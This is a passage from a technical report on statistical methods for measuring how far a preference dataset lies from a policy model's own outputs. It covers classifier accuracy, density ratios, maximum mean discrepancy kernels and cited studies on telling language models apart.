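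### Why p-values don't rank gaps

Suppose the classifier gets 53% of 1,000 test responses right for dataset A, and 51% of 10,000 right for dataset B. If it were guessing at random, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points for A and 0.5 points for B, so the accuracies are 1.9 and 2.0 standard deviations above chance. The one-sided p-values are about 0.03 for A and 0.02 for B. B has the smaller p-value even though its accuracy is only a third as far above chance.

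The accuracies themselves are a better guide, but they have sampling errors too. The difference between A and B is 2 points with a standard error of 1.7, so we can't tell from these test sets which dataset is farther from the policy.

The size of the test set also determines which gaps the test can detect. If the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and the significance level is $\alpha$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate probability of a significant result as

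$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At the 5% level, a classifier with a true accuracy of 53% has a 60% chance of a significant result on 1,000 test responses and a 99.5% chance on 5,000. But every response in the test set is one fewer for training, and a flexible classifier needs many training examples before its accuracy rises much above chance.

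### From accuracy to total variation

With equal numbers of responses from each source, the best strategy is to guess whichever source is more likely to write the response in question. For a single prompt, with $\mu$ the dataset's distribution and $\pi$ the policy's, this strategy has accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \max\big(\mu(y), \pi(y)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi)$$

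because $\max(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b + |a-b|)$ and each distribution sums to one. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same result for telling human text from AI text, in terms of the smallest possible error rate, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. In the earlier example, 90% of the dataset's responses and 50% of the policy's have bullet points. Guessing "dataset" whenever there are bullet points is right 70% of the time, which is 1/2 plus half of the total variation of 0.4.

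A classifier given both the prompt and the response has a best possible accuracy of 1/2 plus half the off-policy gap, which was defined earlier as the total variation averaged over prompts. If the classifier is given only the response, it can miss part of the gap. In the example where the dataset uses more bullet points than the policy for mathematics and fewer for chat, the overall rates are equal, so a classifier given only whether a response has bullet points does no better than chance, while one also given the topic is right 70% of the time.

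A trained classifier is rarely the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the gap. If its true accuracy is $a$, the total variation is at least $2a - 1$, which is 0.5 for an accuracy of 75%. An accuracy of 52% could mean that the distributions are close, or that the classifier was too simple or had too little training data to find the difference.

Even the best classifier would struggle to tell the policy's responses from the earlier dataset that has no refusals but otherwise matches the policy. Refusals make up 1% of the policy's responses, so the total variation is 0.01 and the highest possible accuracy is 50.5%. By the formula above, a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level takes about 86,000 test responses.

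### Density ratios

Accuracy loses information here because it counts a confident guess the same as a coin toss. Among 2,000 test responses, half from each source, about ten would be refusals, all from the policy. If the sources were the same, the chance of all ten coming from the policy would be about one in a thousand. A classifier that had learned to associate refusals with the policy would have strong evidence of a difference, but this evidence would be hard to see in its accuracy because it would be guessing on the other 1,990 responses.

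Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the classifier's estimated probabilities instead of its accuracy. Let $p(x,y)$ be the true probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ came from the dataset. With equal numbers from each source, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{p(x,y)}{1 - p(x,y)} = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

A classifier with accurate probabilities estimates the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the dataset is than the policy to produce a given response. It does not need either source's own probabilities. Averaging the log of this ratio over the dataset's responses estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$. Averaging it over the policy's responses and reversing the sign estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$.

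In the bullet-point example, the ratio is 1.8 for a response with bullet points and 0.2 for one without. The two averages, 0.37 and 0.51, are the same KL divergences as before. The largest inverse ratio, $1/0.2 = 5$, is the coverage ratio for this feature. In simulations with normally distributed data, Cai and colleagues found that tests based on the average log-ratio detected differences more often than tests based on the accuracy of the same type of classifier.

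The estimates become unreliable when the sources are easy to tell apart. If a classifier gives every dataset response a 0.999 probability of coming from the dataset, the KL estimate is 6.9, and if it gives them 0.9999, the estimate is 9.2. A thousand test responses are too few to determine which is right, since the expected number of exceptions is one in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Coverage is even harder to estimate because it depends on the largest ratio, which is likely to belong to a response so rare that the classifier's training data included few examples like it.

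In *Advantage-Aligned Active Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) use a learned density ratio to decide which old data an agent should train on. Their network compares the agent's recent actions with those in a fixed dataset, and scores dataset actions highly if the current policy often takes them. They argue that the ratio alone isn't enough, because an action typical of the policy can still be a bad one. They therefore multiply the ratio by a factor that grows with the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than what the policy usually does.

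### How easily classifiers tell models apart

Much of the text in public preference datasets comes from other language models, so how well a classifier can tell two models apart roughly indicates how well it could tell preference data from the policy's own responses. In the most detailed study, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of several models to the same prompts. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 responses per model to predict the source and tested it on the other 1,000, using only the first 512 tokens of each response. The table shows some of their results for pairs of models and the total variation that each accuracy implies.

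| Sources compared | Accuracy | Total variation, at least |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training | 96.8% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding and temperature sampling | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temperature and top-k sampling | 50.0% | 0 |

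Classifiers distinguished all ten pairs of chat models from different companies with at least 97.2% accuracy, and a five-way classifier reached 97.1%, where chance is 20%. A classifier could probably tell a typical multi-model preference dataset from any policy's outputs almost perfectly. Models in the same family are harder to tell apart, which gives some support to the looser usage that counts data from the same family as on-policy, but 85.5% accuracy still indicates a large gap.

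The comparison with greedy decoding shows how loose the lower bound can be. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the model gives only one response to each prompt. Temperature sampling almost never reproduces a long response exactly, so the true total variation must be close to 1, yet the classifier was right only 59.6% of the time. It can't predict the exact wording of the greedy response to a new prompt, so it has to rely on patterns that recur across prompts. Its accuracy may even be more useful than the true total variation for predicting the effects of training, because a policy can also learn those patterns from one prompt and apply them to another.

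Sun and colleagues then altered the responses to find out which patterns the classifier uses. For the five chat models, accuracy was still 95.1% without punctuation and formatting marks, and 88.9% with the words in random order. It was 91.4% on another model's paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. When a placeholder replaced all the text and only the formatting marks remained, accuracy was 73.1%. So the models differ in formatting, word choice and content, and no simple clean-up would make one model's data look like another's.

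In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the same with image captions. Given a caption from one of four models, a small classifier identified the model 99.5% of the time. With three models, a classifier given only a list of keywords from each caption was right 92.9% of the time.

Training can also shrink the gap. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling their responses apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning on a dataset's chosen responses, which Rafailov and colleagues sometimes did before DPO, would bring the policy measurably closer to the data. But the experiment compared the two trained models with each other, not with ChatGPT.

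### Why long responses push accuracy to the top

A small difference in each token can add up to a very large difference over a whole response. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap between two distributions as $\mathrm{BC} = \sum_y \sqrt{\mu(y)\,\pi(y)}$, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Since the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product,

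$$\mathrm{TV} = 1 - \sum_y \min\big(\mu(y), \pi(y)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{BC}$$

If tokens are independent, the coefficient for a whole response is the product of the coefficients for its tokens. A coefficient of 0.99 per token reflects a modest difference, about the same as between a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 36% of the time. Over 300 tokens, the coefficient falls to $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so total variation is at least 0.95 and the best classifier is right at least 97.5% of the time.

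The coefficient also gives an upper limit, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - \mathrm{BC}^2}$. The table uses both limits to show how accurate the best classifier could be.

| Overlap per token | First 20 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 51–60% | 63–84% |
| 0.99 | 59–79% | 97.5–99.9% |
| 0.95 | 82–97% | above 99.99% |

At 300 tokens, a source with an overlap of 0.95 per token scores at most 2.5 points higher than one with an overlap of 0.99. Ranking them would be hard with a test set of ordinary size, and a trained classifier's own mistakes could easily reverse the order. On the first 20 tokens, the best classifier's scores for the two sources would be clearly different. Accuracy on full responses can therefore show that another model wrote the data, but it is a poor measure of how different that model is from the policy.

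*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that total variation between sets of $n$ independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast in $n$ unless the distributions are identical. But the tokens in a response aren't independent. If a model opens every answer with "Certainly!", the first word gives the classifier most of the evidence that habit can provide. Schnell points out that extra text can't make the best classifier worse but may not make it better. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues could identify which of the five chat models wrote a response with about 50% accuracy from a single token, and the gains began to level off after 256 tokens.

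A developer could also measure the gap by how many tokens the classifier needs to reach, say, 75% accuracy. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives that the length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the difference per token, so a source half as different needs about four times as much text. As the source became more different, the token count would keep falling even after accuracy on full responses had stopped rising, at least until a single token was enough.

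Lopez-Paz and Oquab found a similar problem with images. Their classifiers separated real photographs from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They got a usable ranking by giving the classifier features from a network trained on natural photographs. They also recommend making the classifier less flexible, or using the area under its training curve, so that two sources with the same final accuracy can still get different scores.

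### Making the measurement usable

A classifier uses any difference that helps it separate the two sets, including differences caused by how the responses were collected. The simplest check for this is to run the whole procedure on two independent sets of samples from the policy. Accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is consistently higher, something other than the policy's distribution differs between the two sets, such as the software version, the system prompt or the maximum length. Repeating the check with new samples and new splits also shows how much accuracy varies by chance.

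Length needs a separate control. In the largest part of Żatuchin's data, a limit of 1,024 output tokens cut off 83% of one system's answers mid-sentence, and a classifier could use these cut-offs to identify the system. Żatuchin therefore kept only the first 800 characters of every answer. This lowered the accuracy of a classifier that saw only text length from 37–39% to 31.7%, about the same as always guessing the most common system. The accuracy of the classifier that saw the text itself barely changed, from 98.1% to 97.8%, so the cut-off answers were not what made the systems easy to identify.

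Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, the average log-probability per token of human text was −5.48 for passages of 10 tokens and −3.46 for passages of 200. At 200 tokens, the difference between human and machine text was only 0.46. Someone comparing short policy responses with long dataset responses could easily mistake a difference in length for a difference in wording.

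The policy's decoding settings should stay the same across all datasets being compared. In the definition of the gap, $\pi$ means sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, so with greedy decoding the classifier would measure the distance to a different distribution. If the settings behind the dataset are known, sampling the policy again with those settings shows how much of the gap they explain. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that identifying a model from its text is also sensitive to the system prompt. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose system prompts varied.

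Formatting can account for most of a classifier's accuracy. In Żatuchin's study, a classifier using 24 simple statistics, including the share of lines in lists and the rate of bold text, identified the system 95.8% of the time on the shortened answers. Removing the formatting shows how much of the gap comes from the wording. The accuracy with formatting is also worth reporting, because DPO can teach a policy to use bullet points as easily as it can teach anything else.

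Some differences in how answers are collected are hard to remove. Żatuchin's classifier, trained on answers collected in other ways, recognized none of the 120 answers Grok gave using web search, to prompts that often asked for sources. The Grok version may also have changed. So a classifier's accuracy in telling a dataset from a policy partly reflects how the dataset's developers ran their models.

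Prompts also affect the score, because some leave little room for style. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to identify eight models from different families, a task where chance is 12.5%. It was right 95.3% of the time on requests for arguments or advice, but only 35.9% of the time on requests to rewrite a passage. A dataset with many rewriting prompts would therefore look closer to the policy than one with many advice prompts, even if the same models had written both. Scores are comparable between datasets only if the prompts are similar, or if the developer reports scores for each type of prompt separately.

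Modarres and colleagues also show that a weaker classifier can make gaps of different sizes distinguishable again. They used logistic regression on word frequencies, formatting counts and similar features, with about 800 prompts. Accuracy was 61.4% for Llama-3.1 8B against 70B, 66.4% for Llama-3.1 70B against its successor, Llama-3.3, and 72.1% for Llama-3.1 70B against Llama 4 Maverick. These scores are low enough that a larger gap could still raise them, but accuracy reached 99.6% between a Mistral model and a smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate it), which leaves almost no room to measure a larger gap.

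In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems with LoRA, which adds a small learned update to a model's weights, and applied between 5% and 100% of the update. The more of the update they applied, the more easily the classifier could tell the modified model's output from the original's. A developer could make a similar series of models from the policy and find the one whose output the classifier tells from the policy's as accurately as it does the dataset.

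With a weaker classifier, the ranking can depend on which features it uses. With formatting, length and punctuation features, Llama-3.1 70B and 3.3 70B were easier to tell apart (60.3%) than Llama-3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick (56.3%). With word and character frequencies, the order was reversed, at 59.8% for the first pair and 68.6% for the second. The four-point difference with the first set of features is only about twice its standard error, but the nine-point difference with the second set is well beyond chance. Two developers who choose different features could therefore disagree about which of two datasets is closer to the policy. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average features without training a classifier, also requires developers to choose features.

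## How does maximum mean discrepancy measure the gap?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) describes each response by a list of numbers, its features. It averages the features over each source's responses and takes the distance between the two averages. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, made it the basis of a two-sample test that needs no trained classifier. For a single prompt, write $\phi(y)$ for the features of response $y$, with $\mu$ the dataset's distribution and $\pi$ the policy's, as before. Then

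$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\mu, \pi) = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[\phi(z)]\,\big\|^2$$

There can be thousands of features, or infinitely many, but nobody has to write them out. Multiplying out the square leaves only inner products $k(y,y') = \phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')$. The function $k$ is the kernel, and it measures how similar two responses are. With $y, y'$ drawn independently from the dataset and $z, z'$ from the policy,

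$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\mu, \pi) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

The result is large when responses resemble others from their own source more than they resemble the other source's.

Suppose 80% of the dataset's responses to a prompt contain a list and 50% of the policy's do. Let the kernel be 1 if two responses match (both have a list, or neither does) and 0 otherwise. Two dataset responses match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two policy responses with probability $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and a dataset response and a policy response with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The squared MMD is $0.68 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$, so the MMD is about 0.42. The average features are the shares of responses with and without a list, (0.8, 0.2) for the dataset and (0.5, 0.5) for the policy, and the squared distance between them is also $0.3^2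 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$.

The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference between the two sources in the average value of any function from a class determined by the kernel. Here the function with the largest difference gives 0.71 to responses with a list and −0.71 to the rest, so it averages 0.42 on the dataset and 0 on the policy. In general, this function scores a response by its average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the policy. A developer can sort responses by this score to see which kinds account for the gap.

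Suppose someone replaces every fact in the dataset's responses with a falsehood but keeps the layout the same. The squared MMD is still 0.18, because this kernel depends only on whether a response contains a list. If half of the dataset's answers had lists and all of them were false, the MMD between the dataset and a truthful policy that also uses lists half the time would be zero.

### Estimating it from samples

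With $n$ dataset responses and $m$ policy responses to the same prompt, the usual estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \neq i'} k(y_i, y_{i'})}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{j \neq j'} k(z_j, z_{j'})}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, z_j)}{nm}$$

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each response to itself, which is always perfect. Including it would make identical distributions look different. For two sets of ten responses from the policy in the example, the average estimate would be 0.1 instead of 0. Without self-pairs the estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but a single estimate can be negative when the distributions are close. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would make the estimator biased again.

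The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. A thousand responses from each source make about two million pairs, and evaluating a simple kernel on all of them takes little compute. Gretton and colleagues also describe approximations that take linear time.

The off-policy gap is an average over prompts, so a developer can estimate the squared MMD for each prompt and average the results. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead pools all the responses and sets the kernel to zero whenever two responses answer different prompts. With 25 equally common prompts, two random responses answer the same prompt one time in 25, so the pooled score is the per-prompt average divided by 25. The paper's formula omits this factor. The omission doesn't affect the test, but scores based on different numbers of prompts aren't comparable without the factor.

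Either way, the estimate needs at least two independent responses per prompt from each source. A preference pair supplies two responses, but they are often not independent. In orca_dpo_pairs, one response always comes from GPT-4 and the other from LLaMA-13B. Two independent draws from the pooled responses would come from the same model half the time, and would then tend to be more alike than a response from each model. As a result, the estimate is too low on average by a quarter of the squared MMD between the two models. If the policy were an exact mixture of them, the average estimate would be below zero. UltraFeedback has a milder form of the problem, because four different models answered each prompt. One way around it is to compare responses to different but similar prompts, with more weight on the more similar ones. This assumes that each source behaves much the same on similar prompts.

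### Why labels must stay within their prompt

A permutation test turns the estimate into a p-value, as it does for a classifier's accuracy. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles of the source labels give a squared MMD at least as large as the one from the original labels, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) states that such tests assume exchangeability, meaning that if the two distributions are the same, every reassignment of the labels is as likely as the real one. Suppose each prompt has two responses from the dataset and two from the policy. Shuffling the labels within each prompt keeps two responses on each side, as in the real data. Shuffling across all prompts will sometimes put three or four answers about sourdough on the same side.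 The shuffled sets then differ in topic, which the real sets can't, so the comparison is unfair and the test can miss a real difference.

If the sources have unequal numbers of responses per prompt, the opposite error can occur. A dataset with four responses to each coding prompt and two to each chat prompt has a larger share of coding responses than a policy that answers every prompt twice. With a kernel that ignores prompts, shuffling responses across prompts would produce a small p-value even if both sources had the same distribution of responses to each prompt.

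Gao and colleagues' permutation procedure shuffles across prompts, which is valid in their design because both samples draw their prompts at random from the same list. For their main results, they instead drew both samples from the reference model a thousand times, which shows directly how large the statistic gets when the two distributions are the same. Anyone who can sample the policy with little compute can also use this method.

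### Choosing a kernel for text

Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, which is the length minus the Hamming distance. It is fast to compute and detects habits such as a standard opening. But with this kernel, the MMD compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the policy answers "Yes, safe" and "No, dangerous" equally often, while the dataset answers "Yes, dangerous" and "No, safe" equally often. Each word is as common at each position in one source as in the other, so the MMD is zero even though the sources never give the same answer. The kernel also depends heavily on alignment. If two responses are identical except for an extra word at the start of one, almost no positions match.

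Edit distance solves the alignment problem by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. Gao and colleagues tried the kernel $e^{-\text{distance}}$, but two responses 40 edits apart then have a similarity of $e^{-40}$, practically zero. On one comparison with Llama-3 8B, this kernel had a 14% probability of detecting the difference (its power), against 100% for the Hamming kernel.

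Sentence embeddings are vectors that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together. Using them makes the comparison depend more on content. Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity between embeddings, under which two phrasings of the same medical advice should count as nearly the same. That suits their aim of finding changes in meaning, but for preference data it can hide part of the gap, since DPO also trains on the phrasing. As they point out about their own test, a null result means only that the chosen similarity measure reveals no shift. When used as an MMD kernel, cosine similarity also compares only the average direction of the embeddings, so a more varied dataset with the same average would look identical to the policy.

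The Gaussian kernel compares more than the average. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close two responses must be to count as similar. A common choice, described in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), is the median distance between all pairs of samples. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic". As *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) explains, this means the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whereas with most kernels it can also be zero for different distributions. The guarantee applies to the embeddings rather than the text, so no kernel on embeddings can distinguish two responses that have the same embedding.

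A characteristic kernel can still be nearly useless on small samples. For text, the kernel that is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise is characteristic. Suppose the policy has 10,000 equally likely responses to a prompt and the dataset has another 10,000, with none in common. Total variation is 1, the maximum, but the squared MMD is only 0.0002. Ten responses from each source give 90 same-source pairs, and more than 99% of the time none of those pairs match and the estimate is exactly zero. A cruder kernel, such as one that checks for lists, might find a difference with the same twenty responses.

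### Telling a model from an altered copy

Gao and colleagues wanted to help customers check whether a company hosting an open model is running the version it advertises. They gave models 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Each test used a 5% significance level and compared 250 continuations from the original model with 250 from an altered copy, an average of ten per prompt from each. The alterations were quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save money, and a watermark, which favours certain tokens so that the text can be recognized later.

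The Hamming kernel's median power was 77.4%, the highest of the tests they compared. The median conceals large differences between models:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The false-alarm rate was 4–7%, so a test with a power of 6% or 8% detected real differences about as often as it raised false alarms. The Hamming kernel was also weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Its power rose slowly with more samples, while the other tests reached full power, so a kernel with a stronger guarantee can work better when data is plentiful.

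Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 steps, the MMD test had more than 50% power to detect the change, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A policy can therefore move detectably away from its starting point very early in training. They also used MMD to measure distances between 13 chat models, and found that models from the same family were usually closer to each other than models of the same size were.

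On a coding benchmark, the MMD between versions of the models correlated only moderately with their difference in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.392$). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy because both versions were nearly always wrong, in different ways.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the same test on harder cases in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Its power to detect 8-bit quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which agrees with some of Gao and colleagues' results, such as those for Llama-3.1 8B. The test worked well at first for larger models, but its power fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of the responses came from the quantized model.

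Cai, Shi and colleagues also warn that two deployments of the same model can have a large MMD, even when a reputable provider such as Together.ai runs one of them, and conclude that nobody should fully trust the test. They cite Gao and colleagues, whose audit flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints but none of Together's. One flagged endpoint, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B, was as far from the weights that Meta published as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The provider may have changed the model, or its software may sample differently, and we can't tell which from the MMD. To support the software explanation, Cai, Shi and colleagues report that no output from the hosted models exactly matched a local copy's on 100 prompts, even with greedy decoding. But that is weak evidence of a large difference in distribution, because a tiny rounding error can change one token and with it the rest of the response.

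The test's low power to detect quantization matters less for preference data, because the responses often come from a different model. Outside the Llama family, Gao and colleagues' test distinguished every pair of different models 100% of the time. The deployment problem matters more, because changing software mid-project could shift every measured gap.

### Hidden states and nearest neighbours

*Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kernel based on a language model's hidden states, its internal vectors for each token. The resulting score, Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), is the unbiased estimate of squared MMD between generated text and real web text. KTD runs each text through GPT-2-large, which produces 1,280 numbers per token. It projects these onto 128 random directions and records how the tokens are spread along each one, which gives 8,192 numbers per text. It then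 adds the hidden state of the last token, which depends on the whole text, and applies a Gaussian kernel to the combined features. The bandwidth and the weights are set using a separate set of real texts and stay fixed for all comparisons.

Two sets of 1,024 real texts scored 0.000 against each other. Texts that jumped between unrelated passages scored 0.043, texts that repeated themselves scored 0.246, and 1,024 copies of a single passage scored 1.020. Among trained models, an ordinary transformer scored 0.017, and several diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps, scored between 0.026 and 0.173. The texts were generally around a thousand tokens long. At that length, a good classifier could probably tell most of these models' texts from real ones almost perfectly.

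Opposite faults in a set of texts can partly cancel, because the score compares average features. When about 40% of the texts repeated themselves and the rest jumped between passages, the score was 0.029. The repetitive texts alone would have contributed about 0.04, so the others must have moved the average back towards that of real text. A dataset drawn from many models could also end up closer to a policy than a dataset from any one of them.

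Jiang and colleagues also show why MMD misses rare differences. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of one source's responses come from another distribution $R$, and the rest follow the other source's distribution $P$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R\big) = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, R)$$

Replacing 20% of the responses therefore produces only 4% of the squared distance that replacing all of them would, which explains why the audit's mixtures were so hard to detect. The dataset in the earlier example lacks refusals, which make up 1% of the policy's responses. Its coverage ratio is infinite, but its squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most 0.0002. In the dataset where 10% of the responses come from the policy, coverage is far better, but the squared MMD is still 81% of what it would be if none did. Jiang and colleagues recommend separately reporting the frequencies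 of important kinds of response. For preference data, those might include refusals.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares nearest neighbours instead of averaging features. The test pools two samples of embeddings and checks, for each point in the reference sample, whether its nearest neighbours also come from that sample. If the two distributions are the same, then with 250 points per sample and one neighbour per point, about 125 reference points should have a neighbour from the reference sample. A much higher count is evidence that the distributions differ.

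In simulations with samples of this size from normal distributions, MMD was better at detecting a shift in the mean, while ASK-NN was better at detecting a change in variance. Detecting a change in variance could matter for preference data, because responses from many models may vary more than one policy's even if the average is the same. On human and GPT-4 abstracts, both methods did well at moderate sample sizes, but ASK-NN's built-in formula for the p-value gave the wrong false-alarm rate. Computing the p-value by shuffling the labels instead fixed this.

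The formula would also be wrong on preference data because a response's nearest neighbour is often another answer to the same prompt. If each prompt has two answers from each source, only one of the other three comes from the same source as the response, so the expected share of same-source neighbours is a third rather than a half. Shuffling within prompts also corrects for this.

### Differences that are irrelevant to the purpose

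With enough data, a statistical test will detect almost any difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great. It answered "yes" 87.0% of the time when the question called him "RA Fisher" and 94.8% when it called him "R.A. Fisher". A test on 168,700 answers to each version gave a p-value of practically zero. The test was correct, since the two probabilities do differ, but few people would care about a difference caused by full stops.

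Their remedy is a composite null hypothesis, which states that a distribution equals some member of a set of acceptable distributions, instead of one particular reference. The user lists wordings that should count as equivalent and estimates the probability of "yes" for a random selection of them. The user then rejects the null only if the new question's probability is farther than a threshold from every one of those estimates. In their experiment, this greatly reduced rejections for the added full stops, but the test could still detect the change when the question called Fisher a eugenicist instead of a statistician.

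This remedy is expensive, since collecting the answers for this one yes-or-no question took about 20 million model calls and 100 hours on a single GPU, and cost about $200. The theory covers only binary answers and assumes that the acceptable probabilities are spread evenly over a range. Adding more wordings also reduces statistical power, because it becomes more likely that one of the estimates will land near the new question's by chance.

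Simpler versions exist. Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks individual tokens instead of distributions. It pools the scores of several acceptable hardware and software set-ups and flags only results outside the range of those scores.

A developer measuring an off-policy gap could sample the policy under several settings that ought to be equivalent, such as different software versions or minor changes to the system prompt. The gap would then be the MMD from the dataset to the nearest of these samples, and the developer could use the distances among the samples to judge how large a gap matters. It is difficult to decide which settings to treat as equivalent. Different dates in the system prompt probably qualify, but a different preference for bullet points doesn't,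 because DPO can teach that preference.

### When MMD is a better scale than accuracy

MMD's main advantage is that it can keep rising after a classifier's accuracy has reached its maximum. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of the dataset's responses to a prompt have one embedding and all of the policy's have another. A classifier can then be right every time, however close the two embeddings are, but the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel increases with the distance between them.

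| Distance between embeddings | Best accuracy | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 100% | 0.24 |
| $\sigma$ | 100% | 0.79 |
| $2\sigma$ | 100% | 1.73 |
| $4\sigma$ | 100% | 2.00 |

MMD also levels off, at 2, so the bandwidth must be wide enough for the datasets being compared. It must also be the same for all of them, as in KTD. If the median rule were applied separately to each dataset, a more distant dataset would get a larger $\sigma$, which would cancel part of the difference. ASK-NN is less suitable as a scale because its count stops rising once every nearest neighbour comes from the same source.

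MMD can also do better when data is scarce, since it needs no responses for training. With 250 continuations from each version, Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit quantization of 70-billion-parameter Llama models every time. Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 responses from each version of such a model and got 50–52% accuracy. The two studies used different prompts and temperatures, so their results aren't directly comparable. Sampling repeatedly from the same few prompts may have made the small difference easier for Gao and colleagues to detect.

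Classifier accuracy is the better measure when nobody knows in advance which features matter, because a classifier learns them from the data while a fixed kernel can miss them entirely. Accuracy is also easier to interpret because it translates directly into a lower bound on total variation. MMD gives a bound too, since total variation is at least $\sqrt{\mathrm{MMD}^2/2}$ for a kernel with values between 0 and 1. This bound is exactly 0.3 in the list example, but it is often weak for long texts. For the transformer that scored 0.017 on KTD, it is only 0.09. MMD values from different kernels also can't be compared, so a developer needs reference points, such as the distance between two known models on the same prompts.

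Both methods rely on samples alone, although the developer can also compute the probability that the policy gives to every response in the dataset.

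## What do the policy's own probabilities reveal?

A developer can run every response in the dataset through the policy and record the probability it gives to each token. This takes one pass per response and no sampling, and DPO already does it for the reference policy. The total log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

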